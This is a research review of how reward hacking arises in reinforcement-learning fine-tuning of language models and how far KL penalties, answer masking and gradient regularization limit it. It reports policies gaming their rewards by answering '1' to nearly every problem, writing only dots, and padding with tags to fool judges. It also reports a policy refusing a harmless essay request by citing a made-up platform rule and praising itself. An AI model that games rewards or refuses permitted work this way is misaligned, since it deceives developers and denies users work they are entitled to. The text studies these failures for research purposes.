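Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. They sampled eight responses to each problem and used a KL penalty with β = 0.005. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed. Over the last 50 training steps, the model gave "1" as its final answer to nearly every problem. Its average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of 2, with one point for agreement and one for correct formatting. Its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

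The process reinforces itself. If "1" wins the vote on some problems, training makes it more likely there. The same weights produce the answers to every problem, so "1" also becomes more likely elsewhere and starts to win those votes. Once seven of the eight responses agree, GRPO's rescaling gives the dissenting response a score of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, even if the dissenter is right. When all eight agree, the reward favours none of them. Only the KL penalty then pulls the model back, with a weight of 0.005. (The proof by Ye and colleagues that the collapsed state is stable leaves this pull out.)

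The reasoning can be correct even when the final answer is wrong. In one printed response, the model had to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

Ye and colleagues plot the KL divergence but don't state totals in nats. They describe the collapsed model's overall divergence as low. It rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. This is good evidence that a reward hack can persist under an ordinary KL penalty while most of the response stays close to the base model.

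The overall KL curve can stay low even when the policy changes a lot at one token. Suppose the policy always writes "1" where the base model would do so once in 10,000 tries. The true divergence at that token is 9.2 nats, and the project's estimate, u − 1 − ln u, gives 8.2. That estimate adds only 0.016 nats per token to the average over a 500-token response, which would be easy to overlook in a training log.

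### What it costs to change only the answer

According to Ye and colleagues, the penalty itself encourages the model to change the answer rather than the reasoning, because the answer is only a few tokens long.

The arithmetic supports the claim that the answer adds little to the KL penalty. At β = 0.005, the 9.2 nats for an unlikely "1" add a penalty of 0.046, while agreeing with the majority earns a reward of 1. Shifting 200 reasoning tokens by 1 nat each would add a penalty of 1 and cancel that reward. Average reward rose by 0.642 during the collapse, which would be enough to offset 128 nats.

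By the log-odds formula, once "1" is the majority answer, β would have to be about 0.11 to bring its optimal share down to one half. That is 22 times the weight in this run and close to the 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. GRPO's rescaling of rewards would change the exact threshold.

Even 0.11 may be too low, because the project added its KL estimate to the loss. Tang and Munos showed that training then penalizes the reversed divergence at each token, which hardly depends on how rare the new answer was under the base model. With a fixed extra reward of 1 and β = 0.005, the optimal policy under a reversed penalty writes "1" about 99.5% of the time, whether the base model writes it once in 10,000 tries or once in 10 million.

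But a policy can sometimes reach the same answer with less KL divergence by changing the reasoning too. Suppose the base model ends with "1" in 1% of its responses to a problem, usually after a mistake in the working. Conditioning the base model on that outcome gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, half that of forcing "1" after a correct derivation. Conditioning also makes the mistake more common, so the policy that minimises KL would corrupt the reasoning as well as the answer.

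At this β, the 4.6 nats saved are worth only 0.023 in reward, and the model would have to learn a different mistake for each problem, whereas writing "1" in the answer box works on every problem. Ease of learning probably explains the concentration on the answer better than the KL penalty does. Training the same model with several values of β, including zero, would help separate the two explanations.

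### Leaving the answer out of the update

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose masking the tokens inside the answer box, so that the update directly adjusts only the reasoning and the formatting around it. The answers are still used to calculate the reward, but the model can make an answer more common only by changing what leads up to it.

They also changed the reward in two ways. First, each response's reward is the share of the group that gave the same answer, instead of all or nothing. Second, the model looks at pairs of its own solutions and gives a short final answer for each pair. Eight solutions make 56 ordered pairs, so the vote includes 64 answers, but the model doesn't have to write 56 more solutions.

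The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, following instructions and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting, best checkpoint | Masked method | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

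The masked method performed nearly as well as training with the correct answers. The figures for majority voting overstate how well it would work in practice, because they come from the best checkpoint before the collapse, which a developer without correct answers could not easily identify.

Partial masking is the best evidence that updates to the answer tokens cause the collapse. When these tokens received a quarter of the usual reward signal, training stayed stable. At half, accuracy slowly declined, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly. Removing the mask while keeping the other two changes also brought the collapse back.

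A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was less vulnerable to reward hacking but still affected. With majority voting, it improved from 76.3% to 79.8% on the validation problems and then fell to 75.1%. With masking, it reached 80.6% and finished at 80.3%.

Ye and colleagues also offer a proof that masking prevents the collapse. They argue that forcing agreement through the reasoning would take an amount of KL that grows with the reasoning's length. This assumes that the policy must depart from the base model at a fixed fraction of the reasoning tokens. But the policy could write one false sentence, "so the answer is 1", just before the box and then copy the number into it, as the base model would. That would take a few unlikely tokens, however long the reasoning was. The proof doesn't rule this out, but masking worked in practice, with no sign of this shortcut over ten passes through the training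 data.

### Other collapses under a small penalty

The same project tested a confidence reward, which is higher for responses that the model itself rates as likely. This led to confident repetition and a spike in KL divergence. A KL penalty weight of 0.005 didn't prevent the repetition. Repetition can therefore move a policy far from its base model, even though some loops add little KL once established.

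In another run, on open-ended writing, the reward favoured answers whose tokens the model could predict with certainty. The model eventually wrote only three dots between its answer tags for nearly every request. Masking the answer prevented this, and the masked model scored 4.04 on a writing benchmark, compared with 3.52 for the unmasked model just before it collapsed. Ye and colleagues do not report the KL of the three dots. The dots may have added little KL, since people often use them as a placeholder in templates, but that is a guess about the base model.

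Scoring the reasoning instead of the answer did no better. In three runs, separate reward models scored the quality of each solution's reasoning. Within roughly 40 steps, accuracy fell from about 53% to 2.2% in one run and to zero in the other two.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues trained a model with a KL penalty to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from a chatbot, and its questions became formulaic. This can take little divergence if the base model already uses the formula occasionally, because the trained model can still vary the wording.

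### A judge fooled at every penalty weight

When no program can check a response, developers often ask another language model to score it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy would exploit such a judge. They treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the true standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies using the smaller judges' scores as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained policies.

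Judges that gave a score without first writing out any reasoning were easy to exploit. Their scores for the policy climbed, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This happened even though the largest of these judges, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty would help by using that judge to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They measured divergence from the original instruction-tuned model. The policy showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

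Liu and colleagues write that the policies could reach high scores from the training judge at KL penalty weights above 0.01. They probably meant below 0.01, because a stronger penalty should make high scores harder to reach. If so, the stronger penalties limited how far the policies could raise the judge's score but did not prevent the loss of real quality.

The hacking survived a wide range of penalties. Liu and colleagues do not state the divergence of any policy, however, so the experiment does not show that the hacking took few nats. On a reward scale from 0 to 9, a gain of 4 points would offset the penalty for 40 nats of divergence even at β = 0.1, and for 4,000 nats at β = 0.001. The heavy-tail theorem cannot explain the hacking, because it requires rewards with no upper limit and this scale ends at 9.

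GRPO may also have weakened the penalty during training, because it divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation. At β = 0.1, each extra nat of divergence must raise the score by 0.1 points to offset the penalty if the standard deviation is 1 point, but by only 0.01 points if it is 0.1. The same β therefore limits divergence less as the scores of the policy's responses become more similar. This is one reason to be careful when comparing values of β between projects.

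In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published an earlier experiment with a similar design, in which one model served as the true standard and others were trained to imitate it. As Liu and colleagues point out, they also found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve results by the true standard. A penalty can slow a policy's movement towards responses that the reward model overrates without directing it towards better ones. If that is all it does, stopping training earlier could have much the same effect.

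In runs without a KL penalty, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmless requests when the judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, followed by praise for the refusal and a made-up policy banning essays of that kind. gpt-oss-120b also gave these responses high scores. On a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of several much stronger models.

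These runs had no KL penalty, so they are evidence about judges and not about KL. The behaviour's KL from the original Llama model might have been fairly low, since an instruction-tuned model can already write refusals, or high, since it would hardly ever refuse to write such an essay and then praise itself for refusing. Running the saved responses through the original model and adding up the log-ratios would show which is true.

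### Hacks that a penalty deters

A KL penalty should work better when the hack needs many tokens that have low probability under the reference model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) describe a likely example in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, with another small Qwen model judging the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Although the judge was given the correct answer, the policy trained without a penalty learned to get undeservedly high scores by filling its responses with excess brackets and new HTML tags.

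The table shows accuracy on test problems, as measured by a program that checked the final answer.

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge's score, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge's score, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge's score, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program's check, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

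The larger model trained usefully with the penalty but failed almost completely without it. The penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy by only 3.5 points, about as much as unpenalised runs differed from each other. Both penalised models were still much less accurate than the models trained on the program's check.

Ackermann and colleagues don't report how likely the brackets and tags were under the original model. If each new tag was unlikely, the KL would have added up as it does for a string of unrelated tokens, whereas a wrong final answer may need only one unlikely token.

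The KL penalty also helped when the reward came from a learned reward model. On general requests, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time after training without the penalty and 52.8% of the time after training with it. So although the penalty failed at every weight in the judge study, it does not fail with all rewards.

Gradient regularization, which did best in both experiments, doesn't limit divergence. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the training objective, which favours policies whose average reward would change little if their weights moved slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often depend on narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to a response makes a large difference to its score. Their proof covers continuous actions, not text. The method could also still lead to a hack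 that works over a broad range of responses, as answering "1" to everything might.

Another experiment replaced the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. Each round multiplies a response's optimal probability by another factor of exp(r/β), so after i rounds the optimum is the same as with the original reference and a penalty weight of β/i. In practice, the resets nevertheless worked better than a weaker penalty with a fixed reference, so the result evidently depends on the course of training as well as on how far the policy is allowed to move. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts, beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference.

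### When the base model's own mix is worth keeping

A KL penalty can preserve a hack that the base model already produces, because the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds between responses with equal rewards. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, and a faulty checker accepts only these two and rewards both equally. A quarter of the optimal policy's rewarded responses will then be wrong, whatever the penalty coefficient β.

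Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested what happens when training departs from this optimum. They used 64 multiplication problems, such as 3 × 7, and a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible response. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others several problems or all 64 shared one.

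Before reward training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the rewarded responses, averaged over problems. Training without a KL penalty reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16.0%, and individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger under GRPO, where the average share for a shared wrong answer rose by 66 percentage points.

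The number of problems that share a wrong answer matters because all the problems train the same weights. When one problem's checker rejects the answer, training lowers the answer's probability on other problems too, and a checker that accepts it can raise its probability on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made a clear difference.

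In the runs where each problem had its own wrong answer, adding an exact KL penalty and raising β to 0.3 brought the share of wrong answers back to the base model's level and lowered overall accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty undid a correction that unpenalised training had made by itself. It also kept some rejected answers in use, because at β = 0.3 the optimal policy gives an accepted answer only 60% of the time on a problem where the base model did so 5% of the time.

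The penalty should help in the opposite case, where training would amplify a wrong answer that is accepted on every problem. Li and colleagues conclude that it helps only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without it.

The collapse to "1" resembles their case of a wrong answer common to all problems, since majority voting accepts "1" wherever it has become popular. But the guarantee about relative odds offers even less protection there, because it applies only to answers with equal rewards, and once "1" wins the vote, the right answer receives no agreement reward.

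The multiplication experiment is tiny, and Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in the base model themselves. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate. At high rates, training amplified even the wrong answers that only one problem accepted. The effect has yet to be tested in full-sized language models.

Repairing the checker may do more than adjusting β, provided the repair removes the right errors. In another experiment, without a KL penalty, the checker accepted two wrong answers for each of 64 problems, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. Li and colleagues compared removing the shared error from every problem with removing the 64 specific ones, so both repairs eliminated the same number of errors. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when the shared error was removed and 90.9% when the specific errors were. Tripling the learning rate widened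 the gap to 38 percentage points. The checker's pass rate stayed above 97% throughout, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the difference.
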